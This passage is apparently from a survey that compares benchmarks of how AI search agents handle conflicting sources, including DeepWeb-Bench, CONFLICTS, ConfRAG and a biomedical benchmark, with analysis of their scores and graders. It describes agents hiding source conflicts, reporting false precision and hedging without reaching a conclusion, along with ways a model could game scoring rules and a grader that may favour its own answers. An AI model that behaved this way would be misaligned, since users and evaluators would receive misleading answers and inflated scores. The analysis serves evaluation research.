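| Kimi K2.6 | 16.79 | 16.39 | −0.40 | 26.21 | 15.13 | 15.36 |
| Mean | 27.17 | 27.73 | +0.56 | 32.83 | 26.19 | 26.10 |

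Scores varied more between subjects than between models. The average across models was 83.07% for the task on luxury goods and 14.67% for the one on companies that invest in mortgages. Xie and colleagues found that the easiest tasks were in industries with plentiful, uniform filings, and the hardest in industries where analysts have to reconcile companies' non-standard reporting. This is consistent with conflicting evidence lowering scores, but non-standard accounts also make the calculations harder, and the averages don't separate the two causes.

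The agents used few of the tool calls available to them. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.5 calls per task and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 24.8, or about 0.65 and 0.39 calls per cell, counting both searches and page visits. One annual report can answer several questions about a company, so this may be enough to fill in the table. But with so few calls, an agent can do little to check each number against a second source, and it can't notice a disagreement with a source it never opens.

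### What the Calibration scores add

Every model's Calibration score is within 1.4 percentage points of its overall score, and ranking the models by Calibration gives the same order as ranking them overall. Calibration's own contribution to the overall score explains little of this match, because it accounts for only one question in eight. Each model's Calibration score is also within about 1.6 points of its average on the other seven questions. Retrieval scores, by contrast, are between 4.2 and 9.4 points above the overall scores.

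So for these nine models, the Calibration score adds little information beyond the overall score. No model stands out, as at least one probably would if handling doubtful evidence were a distinct skill that some models had and others lacked.

In the paper's results, the two strongest models lead the five in the middle by an average of 5.3 points in Reasoning, 5.0 in Derivation, 3.9 in Calibration and 3.8 in Retrieval. Xie and colleagues write that this lead is largest in Derivation and Calibration, but these averages show the largest lead in Reasoning, and the Calibration lead is only 0.1 points larger than the Retrieval lead.

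Scores for this family could still obscure differences between models, because it mixes conflicting evidence with missing evidence. If half the Calibration cells had conflicting sources and half had no usable source, an agent that always recognised missing evidence but mishandled every conflict would score 50%. An agent with the opposite strengths would get the same score, though a user would quickly notice the difference.

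An agent might also score well by writing "not available" with a plausible reason in every Calibration cell, since it would get full credit wherever that was the reference answer. If "not available" were the reference answer in more than 34.2% of those cells, the agent would beat all nine models without doing any research. Xie and colleagues cap the number of "not available" answers in each task to keep it from becoming a test of abstention, but they don't report what share of Calibration cells have that answer.

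Read literally, the default rules also give credit for a huge range with an estimation method: 1 point if the reference answer is a range and 0.5 if it is "not available". This rewards hedging, which means listing possibilities or expressing doubt without committing to a conclusion. The nine models' low scores suggest that they didn't do this often, or that the grader wouldn't accept it. Training a model on this scoring rule would encourage it to hedge this way.

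### Failure modes in 500 cells

The most direct evidence about disagreement comes from a sample of 500 failing cells, which two human annotators sorted into five categories. Xie and colleagues report the results separately for the four models with the highest overall scores and the other five.

| Failure mode | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete derivation: the right inputs but a mistake in combining them | 31% | 24% |
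| Hallucinated precision | 22% | 38% |
| Silent source choice | 18% | 14% |
| Scope drift | 15% | 12% |
| Retrieval gap: no authoritative source found | 14% | 12% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that more than 70% of failures involve derivation or calibration, but this is true only if silent source choice is included. Incomplete derivation and hallucinated precision together account for 53% of failures among the top models and 62% among the others. Adding silent source choice brings the totals to 71% and 76%.

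The table doesn't show that stronger models are worse at disclosing conflicts, even though silent source choice makes up 18% of their failures and 14% of the weaker models' failures. The percentages in each column add up to 100, so if one kind of error becomes rarer, the others take up a larger share. Hallucinated precision is much less common among the top models' failures. Without it, silent source choice makes up 23% of the remaining failures in both groups (18 out of 78 and 14 out of 62).

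The 18% is also a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents miss or conceal a divergence. Suppose an agent has 1,000 failing cells and 180 of them are silent source choices. The agent failed to report 90% of the conflicts it came across if there were 200 of them, but 20% if there were 900. To calculate the rate, an evaluator would need to know how many divergent cells each agent attempted and, ideally, in how many of these it retrieved both sources.

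Counting only failures also leaves out cases where an agent silently picks one source and happens to match a single-value reference answer. The agent gets full credit, so its cell never enters the sample, but a reader of its answer is as badly informed about the conflict as a reader of MiniMax's answer on XPeng.

A missed second source may be hard to spot in this scheme too. A retrieval gap means that the agent failed to find an authoritative source, so an agent that found one and stopped would not have a gap, even if a second search would have turned up a conflicting figure. The low share of retrieval gaps, 12% to 14%, therefore doesn't show that agents searched widely enough to find disagreements.

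### How far the grader agreed with people

To check the automated grader, two people scored 200 cells, and Xie and colleagues compared their consensus with GPT-5.5's scores. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. This statistic measures how often two graders agree, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cells on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each score. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

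The sample was balanced across score levels. If both graders therefore used each of the four scores a quarter of the time, they would agree by chance on 25% of cells. A kappa of 0.82 would then mean that they agreed on 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.75 = 86.5% of cells and disagreed on about 27 of the 200.

Those disagreements were concentrated in cells whose reference answer was a range, where it was unclear whether an answer fell within the tolerance. Kappa was above 0.90 for precise values and "not available". DeepWeb-Bench doesn't give a separate figure for ranges, so this is a rough estimate. If a third of the sampled cells had ranges and chance agreement was 25% throughout, the human graders and GPT-5.5 would have disagreed on at least about a quarter of the range cells.

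Divergent cells often have ranges as reference answers, so the grader is least reliable on the answers that matter most for measuring how agents handle conflict. A small difference in a range can halve the credit. In the XPeng cell, −7% to −3% covers exactly 80% of the reference range and gets full credit, while −6.9% to −3% covers 78% and gets half.

A high kappa also shows only that people and GPT-5.5 apply the rules in much the same way. If the rules give full credit to an agent that never noticed a conflict, a human grader who follows them will too.

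GPT-5.5 also graded its own answers, and it came first. Xie and colleagues respond that it didn't rank first on every task, and that its task scores have a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average of the other eight models. This is some reassurance, but the correlation would be the same if GPT-5.5 had added two points to its own score on every task. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is only 1.5 points, so even a small bias could have decided first place.

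### Later results

In October 2026, *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported DeepWeb-Bench scores for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper compared ways of presenting web pages to an agent, using the same model with each interface. The model's overall score ranged from 26.59 with a browser tool to 31.11 with the paper's own system. The grader was again GPT-5.5, but the time limit was 60 minutes per task instead of 30.

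Luna, the newer model, didn't beat GPT-5.5's score of 33.37, but it is cheap to run (its deep research tasks cost about 10 to 14 cents each on average), and the set-ups differ too much for a close comparison. Changing the interface moved the score by 4.5 points, almost as much as the gap between first and third place in the original results, so some of the differences between the nine models may also reflect how well each one worked with the software around it.

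Kim and colleagues report only overall scores for DeepWeb-Bench, with no results for Calibration questions or divergent cells, so it is unclear whether newer models are better at reporting disagreement on this benchmark. Kim and colleagues also had to block web pages containing the reference answers, including pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Because the answers are now public, an agent with unrestricted search could score well on a divergent cell by finding the benchmark's own reference range.

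## CONFLICTS and ConfRAG: disagreements in real search results

DeepWeb-Bench gives the same "divergent" label to disagreements with different causes. CONFLICTS, a benchmark that Cattan and colleagues at Google Research published in June 2025, sorts disagreements by cause and defines a different correct response for each. If one page is out of date, the model should give the newer figure. If researchers have reported opposite findings, it should describe both.

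CONFLICTS has 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 search results each. The model gets these results in its prompt and doesn't search for anything itself, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would look for a second source. But every model receives the same pages, which avoids an ambiguity in DeepWeb-Bench, where an agent might miss a conflict because it never opened the second page.

### Five categories and five expected responses

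| Category | Example query | What the pages report | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 10 April 1912; April 1912 | A direct answer, with no alternatives or doubt |
| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by land area; Atlanta by passengers | A combined answer that doesn't present the difference as a debate |
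| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Small studies found benefits; other advice is against it | A neutral summary of the different views |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | The latest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | The correct date, leaving out the wrong one |

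Annotators separate complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. A person could agree that King Fahd airport covers the most land and that Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers, but not that the same television season premiered on two dates. Pages that are on topic but don't answer the query don't count, so a page about the Titanic anchoring in Ireland on 11 April creates no conflict over when it set sail.

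By this test, the two ways of calculating XPeng's average selling price are complementary, because each is correct for its own definition. The American and Chinese trade figures are compatible if the query asks what each country recorded, but they conflict if it asks what the goods were worth, because that question has at most one correct answer. In that case, the model should summarise both figures neutrally. If an annotator instead decided that the American figure was wrong, the category would become misinformation, and the model would be expected to leave that figure out.

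Only the category for conflicting opinions and findings requires a model to present a disagreement neutrally. For misinformation, reporting both answers is a mistake. In one failing response, the model says that the Prison Break season premiered on 4 April and also that it came out on 30 May, which was the date of the last episode. Each statement matches a page in the search results. Under the WikiContradict rule, a response that called the two dates contradictory without taking a side would earn full credit.

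It can be unclear whether a conflict between sources reflects misinformation or a difference of opinion. Cattan and colleagues' instructions to models illustrate misinformation with a query about the capital of Israel, treating Jerusalem as correct and Tel Aviv as incorrect. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem, but most countries don't recognise the city as the capital and keep their embassies in or around Tel Aviv. An annotator could reasonably have put the query in the category for conflicting opinions, which would require a model to explain the dispute instead of leaving it out.

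### How the queries got their labels

Cattan and colleagues took queries from existing datasets that were likely to produce disagreement. They used 162 contentious yes-or-no questions from ConflictingQA, 146 questions from SituatedQA whose answers depend on a place or time, 95 from FreshQA, which covers fast-changing facts, and 55 from QACC, a set of unambiguous questions.

ConflictingQA already came with web pages for both sides. For the other queries, the researchers collected the top ten Google results. They found that Google's short previews could make sources seem to conflict when they didn't. For example, the previews for "When did Toyota first come?" gave the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these referred to different events in the company's history. The researchers therefore extracted the most relevant 512-token passage (roughly 400 words) from each page.

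Two annotators with linguistic training independently read the results for each query, chose a category and explained their choice. They then discussed any differences, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. For queries with a single correct answer, the annotators also wrote it down. They could use an "other" category for conflicts that fit none of the five, but never needed it. Cattan and colleagues dropped 18 queries that had no relevant search results.

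To speed up the work, annotators also saw a short answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from each page. The instructions described these answers as optional hints that might be wrong, but an annotator who saw nine matching hints had little reason to check whether one of the pages actually differed.

Cattan and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed before their discussion, but agreement rates from a later paper give some idea of how hard the task is. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five categories for a new benchmark and a training set that draws partly on CONFLICTS. Its reviewers agreed on the category for 94.8% of the benchmark candidates but only 83.5% of the training examples.

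The final counts in CONFLICTS are:

- **No conflict:** 161
- **Complementary information:** 115
- **Conflicting opinions or research outcomes:** 115
- **Outdated information:** 62
- **Misinformation:** 5

Cattan and colleagues describe 297 of the 458 queries (65%) as conflicting, but that count includes queries with complementary answers, which they define as compatible. Excluding those leaves 182 queries (40%) whose answers can't all be right.

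Neither percentage shows how often search results conflict in everyday use. Cattan and colleagues warn that the mix reflects their choice of queries, not the natural frequency of conflict. They attribute the very low misinformation count to search engines ranking unreliable pages lower. The benchmark has only five such cases, so it provides almost no evidence about how models handle false sources.

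### What the 2025 models did

Cattan and colleagues tested each model with four prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a concise answer with citations, based only on the search results. In the two-step version, the model first predicted the category, and a second prompt then included its prediction. The one-step prompt described all five categories and asked the model to choose one and answer in the same response. The last prompt gave the model the annotators' category label. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the expected behaviour.

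| Model | Ordinary prompt | Two steps | One step | Correct label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

The low scores under the ordinary prompt didn't come mainly from wrong facts. For queries with a single correct answer, between 87.3% and 92.1% of responses contained it. On average, the search results supported at least 90% of the factual sentences in each model's responses. A response can do well on both measures and still present an old figure as a valid alternative to a new one, or give only one side of a debate.

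Results by category for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking show where the problem was largest:

| Prompt | No conflict | Complementary information | Outdated information and misinformation | Conflicting opinions or research outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 78.4 | 83.3 | 74.2 | 36.2 |
| Two steps | 74.7 | 83.3 | 75.8 | 73.3 |
| One step | 71.0 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 69.8 |
| Correct label given | 90.1 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 87.9 |

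On conflicting opinions, the model's score rose from 36.2% to 87.9% when the prompt included the correct label. The model could evidently write a balanced summary but often didn't without the label. In the failures Cattan and colleagues read, models gave only one viewpoint or strongly favored one of several.

The 87.9% score is weak evidence that the model noticed the disagreement, because the prompt had already revealed it. The two-step score of 73.3% is better evidence, since the model had to recognise the conflict itself, but the researchers had still told it that conflicts might exist and described the possible kinds. Search agent users usually provide neither the warning nor the descriptions, so the ordinary prompt is the closest of the four to everyday use.

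### Hedging where sources agree

Cattan and colleagues also found the opposite error, unnecessary hedging, when they read 40 responses in which Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking had not followed the expected behaviour. When sources agreed, or differed only because some were old, these responses often expressed uncertainty or listed several possible answers.

One query is how many people have been on the International Space Station. A failing response gives 258 as of May 2022, then adds that other sources put the number above 260. A successful one gives 279 as of March 2024 and mentions 258 and 244 as older figures. The failing response presents a change over time as a dispute between sources.

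Drawing a model's attention to conflict can make this error more common. With the one-step prompt, the share of acceptable responses to queries without a conflict fell from 78.4% to 71.0%, while the share for conflicting opinions rose by 33.6 points. If every query belonged to one of these two categories, the one-step prompt would raise the overall score only if more than 18% of queries involved conflicting opinions. For the two-step prompt, the threshold would be about 9%. Conflicting opinions account for 42% of the CONFLICTS queries in these two categories, so the benchmark makes prompts about conflict look more useful than they might be for ordinary searches.

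Newer models also report conflicts that aren't there. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model from Google's cheaper line, on 96 queries from the no-conflict category. The model assigned 25% of them to one of the other four categories. Some of these errors would do little damage, since a model that mistakes agreement for complementary information would just combine matching answers. But if it mistook agreement for a clash of opinions, it would describe a debate that doesn't exist.

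### The same model with another grader

CONFLICTS used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade whether each response followed the expected behaviour. The grading prompt contained the query, a description of the category and its expected behaviour, a few good and bad examples, and the response. Cattan and colleagues compared the model's grades with human judgements on 100 examples and found an accuracy of 0.89.

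The grader did not have access to the search results, so it could recognise a summary that looked balanced but could not check whether it included every position in the sources. The separate citation check should catch an invented viewpoint, but not one the response left out.

Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment on 406 of the queries. They used the original answer prompt word for word but their own grading set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the responses and was again the main grader. Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded the same responses.

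| Prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original result | Rerun, Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader | Rerun, Gemini 3.8 Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| With its own predicted category | 75.1 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| With the correct category | 88.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 |

Under the ordinary prompt, the same model scored 22 points higher than in the original study. Khatri and colleagues note that their grader rated answers more favourably. Google's changes to the hosted model since 2025 might also have contributed. Giving the model the correct category still helped, but by only 7.4 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, compared with 22.3 originally. The model's own predicted category gave no benefit when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the grader.

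The result for conflicting opinions changed just as much. In the rerun, 82.4% of ordinary responses in this category followed the expected behaviour, compared with 36.2% originally. The original figure came from the version of the model with thinking switched on, but Cattan and colleagues found similar patterns in the other models. The low original score on disputed questions may therefore be due in large part to how strictly the original grader defined a neutral summary.

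High agreement with people isn't enough to show which grader is better. Khatri and colleagues had two people label 100 responses, and their main grader agreed with the human verdict on 92% of them. But about 90% of the responses were acceptable, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.46. Mishra and colleagues found a similar kappa, 0.41, for their panel of three grading models.

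Human reviewers didn't agree perfectly either, with a kappa of 0.67 in both studies. Judging whether an answer meets the instruction "Summarise the different views neutrally" leaves more room for interpretation than checking whether a number falls within a range. Differences of a few points between models on this measure are therefore hard to interpret unless the same grader scored them and the gap persists with a second grader.

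### Can models recognise why sources differ?

Predicting the category is easier to grade because each query has a stored label. The 2025 models chose the right category for 53.1% to 65.3% of queries, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35.2%. In Khatri and colleagues' rerun, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% at its lowest thinking setting, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same queries. More thinking didn't help, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66.7% at its default setting. The study did not include the strongest models available in late 2026, which might do better.

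Models seem to recognise outdated pages without relying on publication dates. When Khatri and colleagues removed every date from the search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash still identified 67.3% of outdated-information queries, down from 69.1%. They suggest that models use the values themselves and phrases such as "former" or "as of". Comparing values works for a count that only goes up, such as visitors to a space station, because the largest figure is normally the newest. It would be less reliable for a price or an unemployment rate, which can rise or fall.

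Because CONFLICTS has so few cases of misinformation, Khatri and colleagues created some by rewriting one search result for each of the 96 no-conflict queries so that it gave a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets of results as misinformation and another 28.1% as having no conflict.

The researchers ran the same test on eleven "decision models", which give a probability for each category and don't write text. Most were worse than Gemini at choosing the misinformation label. But for ten of the eleven, a randomly chosen altered set had at least a 75% chance of receiving a higher probability of misinformation than a randomly chosen original set. The false page had raised the probability of misinformation without making it the most likely label, so a system that passed on only the top label would lose this information.

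CONFLICTS also leaves out cases where the sources can't answer the query, because Cattan and colleagues removed the 18 queries without relevant results. Mishra and colleagues included 128 such cases in their benchmark of 736 examples and expected the model to abstain on them. They trained four small open models to assess each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or decline.

With a 40-word prompt, the untrained models almost never abstained correctly. Their F1 score for abstaining, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of necessary abstentions they made, was at most 0.03 out of 1. After training, it was between 0.84 and 0.93. The share of responses that handled the conflict as expected rose much less, by 3 to 6 percentage points from about 74%.

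Knowing when to abstain and knowing how to present a conflict therefore seem to be partly separate skills. This supports the concern about DeepWeb-Bench's Calibration questions, which combine the two in one score. The evidence is limited because the models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and because the measure of conflict handling agrees poorly with human judgement.

### Covering the answers and the reasons

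ConfRAG, a benchmark presented in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, puts more weight on completeness. Responses are meant to cover the competing answers and the reasons for them. For 57.2% of its 1,814 questions, the sources explicitly contradict one another.

Answer clustering groups sources that give the same answer in different words, so that five pages that agree count as one position. Answer coverage measures how many of the distinct answers a response includes, and reason coverage measures how many of the reasons behind those answers it includes.

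The CONFLICTS query "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" can illustrate the difference. One page explains that dedicated lanes can make a bus faster than a car. Another cites a study finding that driving gets Americans to work twice as fast. Together, the pages give two answers, with one reason for each. The table shows coverage as simple fractions and applies the CONFLICTS rule for complementary information.

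| Response | Answers covered | Reasons covered | Expected behaviour in CONFLICTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Driving is faster." | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | No, because it gives only one perspective |
| "Sources disagree about which is faster." | 2 of 2, if the grader accepts the implied answers | 0 of 2 | No, because it presents a debate |
| "It depends on the city. Bus lanes can make the bus faster, but a US study found that driving was twice as fast for commuters." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Yes |

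Reason coverage penalizes the middle response for noting a disagreement but omitting the bus lanes and the study that would explain it.

The two approaches give different results when one answer is wrong. For the Prison Break query, a response with both dates has full answer coverage, but it fails in CONFLICTS because the later date is an error. An agent rewarded for coverage could learn to repeat false claims for completeness. If it is instead rewarded for giving the response that CONFLICTS expects, it could learn to drop any source it considers mistaken, and when it is wrong about that, the reader never sees the correct answer. This risk is considerable when a model such as Gemini 3.8 Flash misidentifies the type of conflict in 30% of queries.

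A third approach is to check each claim in a response against each source. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split a response into individual claims and have a language model decide whether each document supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. One of their two scores is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The other is the average, over all claims, of

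|*D*⁻| / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|)

where |*D*⁺| is the number of supporting documents and |*D*⁻| the number of contradicting ones. Lower scores are better.

In the paper's example, the question is whether everyone should get vaccinated. Two documents support a plain "yes" and two contradict it by listing exceptions such as severe allergies, so that claim scores 2/4 = 0.5. If the response instead recommends vaccination for most people and mentions the exceptions, all four documents support at least part of the claim, and the score falls to 0.

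Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 contentious questions from ConflictingQA. With an ordinary prompt, between 51% and 54% of the claims in the models' responses had both supporting and contradicting documents. Prompts that asked for balance changed that share by less than two percentage points in either direction.

This is measured differently from the 82.4% that Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved on conflicting opinions in the CONFLICTS rerun, so it may not be as much worse as it looks. A response that gives both sides but states each one flatly can appear to ignore the contradiction. So can a balanced response, if the program that splits it up turns "some researchers believe fasting helps" into "fasting helps". The score can also be too generous. "Experts disagree about fasting" might score a perfect 0 because documents on both sides support it, even though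 it gives none of the reasons.

None of these measures gives credit for deciding which source is right. For queries with contradictory findings, such as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", Cattan and colleagues expect a neutral summary, even if one finding came from a large randomised trial and the other from a small survey.

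## A biomedical benchmark that rewards choosing between conflicting studies

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does give credit for deciding which source is right. The benchmark, published in November, has 3,602 questions about biology and medicine. Each comes with two to four abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, so the models don't search for sources themselves. When the abstracts contradict each other and nothing in them explains why, the model must choose one conclusion, justify it and list the opposing findings as limitations. A neutral summary fails, although CONFLICTS would expect one for contradictory research findings.

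### Four evidence states

Zhang and colleagues sort the questions by how the abstracts relate to each other:

| Evidence state | Example question | What the abstracts report | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | How is the drug interferon associated with leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells? | Interferon treatment is associated with leukopenia; adding the plant compound matrine lowers the risk | Combine the findings |
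| Apparent conflict | How does oxLDL, a damaged form of "bad" cholesterol, affect cytochrome c, a protein involved in cell death? | Muscle cells from the human aorta release more of it; in monocytic cells, a type of blood cell, less of it moves | Give the result for the cell type named in the question |
| Substantive conflict | What is the relationship between the heart hormone ANP and the kidney enzyme renin? | Some rat studies find that ANP stimulates renin, others that it inhibits it | Choose one conclusion (the reference answer is inhibition) and give the opposing findings as limitations |
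| Insufficient evidence | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? | The effects of prolactin on sodium, not the reverse | Say that the abstracts don't establish the relationship, and name the gap |

A conflict is apparent if conditions reported in the abstracts, such as the type of cell or patient, explain why the findings differ, and substantive if they don't. A difference in method alone isn't enough of an explanation. A study that finds no effect counts as evidence, so it can conflict with a study that finds one.

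For apparent conflicts, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the question before giving it to models. The broad question about oxLDL became one about human aortic muscle cells, so a model could answer correctly without noticing that another cell type had given a different result. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a model would explain the difference to a user who asked the broad question.

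### From a knowledge graph to reviewed questions

The questions come from iKraph, a knowledge graph that records relations between things such as drugs, genes and diseases, along with the papers that report those relations. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of these things with at least two papers reporting a positive relation and two reporting a negative one. They took two papers of each kind, removed duplicates, retrieved the abstracts and wrote a question from a template.

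An AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then read each set of abstracts and assigned an evidence state. The graph had recorded opposing relations for every pair, but the agent labelled only 8,890 of the resulting dataset's 88,617 items (10%) as substantive conflicts. It labelled 37% as compatible and 51% as apparent conflicts, so opposing entries in a database are evidently a poor guide to whether studies contradict each other.

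For each conflict, the agent wrote a candidate answer from every relevant abstract and judged which of the other abstracts supported or challenged it. An algorithm ranked the candidates and nominated one as the reference answer. Each abstract starts with a strength between 0.62 and 0.67, depending on the type of paper and the journal's standing, and a candidate's score rises when the abstracts supporting it outweigh those challenging it. Because the starting strengths are so similar, the ranking depends mainly on how many abstracts support or challenge each candidate. The tested models, however, are instructed not to choose an answer solely because of the number of studies.

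Two human domain reviewers independently checked 5,000 nominated items and answered three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the evidence state was right, whether the answer fitted the question and whether the abstracts fully supported the answer. Both reviewers approved 4,165 items on all three questions. A language model then filtered out 563 of these as unclear, leaving 3,602.

| Agent's label | Items reviewed | Items kept | Share kept |
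|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,500 | 1,440 | 96% |
| Apparent conflict | 1,500 | 901 | 60% |
| Substantive conflict | 1,500 | 780 | 52% |
| Insufficient evidence | 500 | 481 | 96% |

Nearly half of the supposed substantive conflicts failed the review or the filter, so the unreviewed labels in the larger dataset should be treated with caution. Zhang and colleagues also kept a substantive conflict only if one conclusion had clearly better support, for instance when a randomised trial contradicted preliminary findings. The benchmark is therefore meant to exclude conflicts with evenly balanced evidence.

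The reviewers agreed on about 88% of the items for each question. But both approved the evidence state of at least 4,165 of the 5,000 items, so Cohen's kappa can't be much above 0.4 for that question. None of the three questions directly asks whether the rival conclusion is weaker, which is what makes a reference answer right in a substantive conflict.

### Three separate tests

Each model takes three tests:

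- **Naming the evidence state.** The model reads the original broad question and the abstracts, and picks one of the four states.
- **Answering in the required way.** The model writes a main conclusion, a justification and the limitations, and cites its sources. A grader checks whether it took the action required for that state, stated its conclusion in the right form, kept to what the abstracts support, covered the important evidence on both sides and stayed consistent throughout. The answer must pass all five checks.
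- **Matching the reviewers' conclusion.** The grader compares the main conclusion with the reference answer. It also checks that the limitations don't take the conclusion back.

On the ANP question, an answer that says only that ANP inhibits renin can pass the third test, but it should fail the second because it omits the studies that found stimulation. A well-argued case for stimulation can pass the second test and fail the third. An answer that describes both groups of studies without choosing fails both tests. Under the second test's grading instructions, declining to choose fails "even if scientifically defensible".

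Models answered every question twice. In the direct setting, Zhang and colleagues gave them the question and the abstracts and asked for a clear main answer that acknowledged contrary findings. In the assisted setting, they also told the models the correct evidence state and how to handle it.

### What eight models did

When asked to name the evidence state, the eight models on average recognised 80.5% of compatible sets, 76.7% of insufficient ones, 50.6% of substantive conflicts and 47.8% of apparent conflicts. Their errors tended to understate the disagreement. They classed 34.9% of substantive conflicts as apparent, which treats a real contradiction as something the study conditions explain. They also classed 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible.

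The next table shows results on the 780 substantive conflicts in the assisted setting. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are shares of the answers that didn't match the reviewers' conclusion.

| Model | Answered in the required way | Matched the reviewers | Failures with no preferred conclusion | Failures with a different, supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.10 | 12.31 | 78.95 | 9.50 |
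| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.44 | 4.10 | 89.30 | 4.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.67 | 7.44 | 80.89 | 7.48 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.05 | 10.64 | 80.77 | 7.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.62 | 9.62 | 74.18 | 12.34 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 23.85 | 13.46 | 63.30 | 18.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 27.05 | 19.10 | 39.78 | 28.53 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 45.00 | 33.85 | 31.59 | 41.86 |

When the evidence was compatible, the same models matched the reference answer 84% to 96% of the time. Most also almost always abstained when the evidence was insufficient. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the reference answer in 99% of the insufficient-evidence cases but only 4.1% of the substantive conflicts. DeepWeb-Bench's Calibration score would not show a gap like this.

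In an automated diagnosis of the 5,376 failed answers, 69.16% hedged by stating no preferred conclusion, while only 1.49% misunderstood the evidence. Models hedged even when instructed to choose in the assisted prompt.

Telling the models to choose raised the share of answers that took the required action from 6.3% in the direct setting to 17.1% in the assisted one. But the share that kept to what the abstracts support fell from 75.2% to 71.4%, and the share that stayed consistent fell from 67.2% to 61.2%. Some models gave reasons that weren't in the abstracts, or chose a conclusion and then withdrew it in the limitations. Agreement with the reviewers rose only from 12.9% to 13.8%. Only 6.8% of the assisted answers passed both the second and the third test.

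The prompt's instruction not to use "quality rankings" may have contributed to the hedging, since a cautious model might have read it as a ban on weighing the evidence at all. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 100 substantive conflicts with a clearer wording that explicitly allowed comparisons of study design. The number of answers that matched the reviewers rose from 6 to 9, a difference that could easily be chance. This model hedged the most, so the result may not apply to the others.

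Several models also answered with little or no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues turned thinking off for the two Qwen models, set GPT-6.1 Terra's reasoning effort to "none" and set Gemini 3.6 Flash's to "minimal". Reasoning might help a model weigh four studies against each other. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash kept its default reasoning and matched the reviewers on only 13.46% of the conflicts, but one model isn't enough to show whether reasoning helps. The results are weak evidence of how stronger models would do with time to think.

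### The argument for choosing

A neutral summary can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. If a randomised trial finds that a drug doesn't work and a preliminary study suggests that it does, "studies disagree" is true but leaves out the most useful fact, that the trial is much better evidence. Many patients couldn't work this out from the details, though a doctor might. In one benchmark question with this kind of conflict, models often put the comparison with the trial under limitations instead of using it to reach a conclusion.

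Neutrality is also easier to fake, because an agent can list two positions without judging either and still get full marks from a grader that checks only whether both appear. To explain why one study deserves more weight, the agent has to compare the studies' designs, their populations and what they measured. A good adjudication also tells the reader more than a neutral summary does, because it both reports the opposing findings and explains how they compare.

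That argument depends on the benchmark distinguishing good choices from bad ones, and the results give reason to doubt that it does. Across all eight models, 862 assisted answers matched the reviewers' conclusion. In another 815, the model committed to a different conclusion that at least one of the abstracts supported. So when models chose a supported conclusion, they agreed with the reviewers about 51% of the time, roughly the same as a coin toss between two opposing conclusions. The figure was 55% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 45% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

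This calculation is rough because some questions have more than two possible conclusions and the diagnosis labeled 14% of failures "other". But it suggests either that these models are bad at weighing evidence or that the abstracts often don't contain enough information to determine which conclusion is better. In the second case, the score mostly measures how readily a model picks a side, and a model could raise its score by picking at random.

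### When the reference answer is open to dispute

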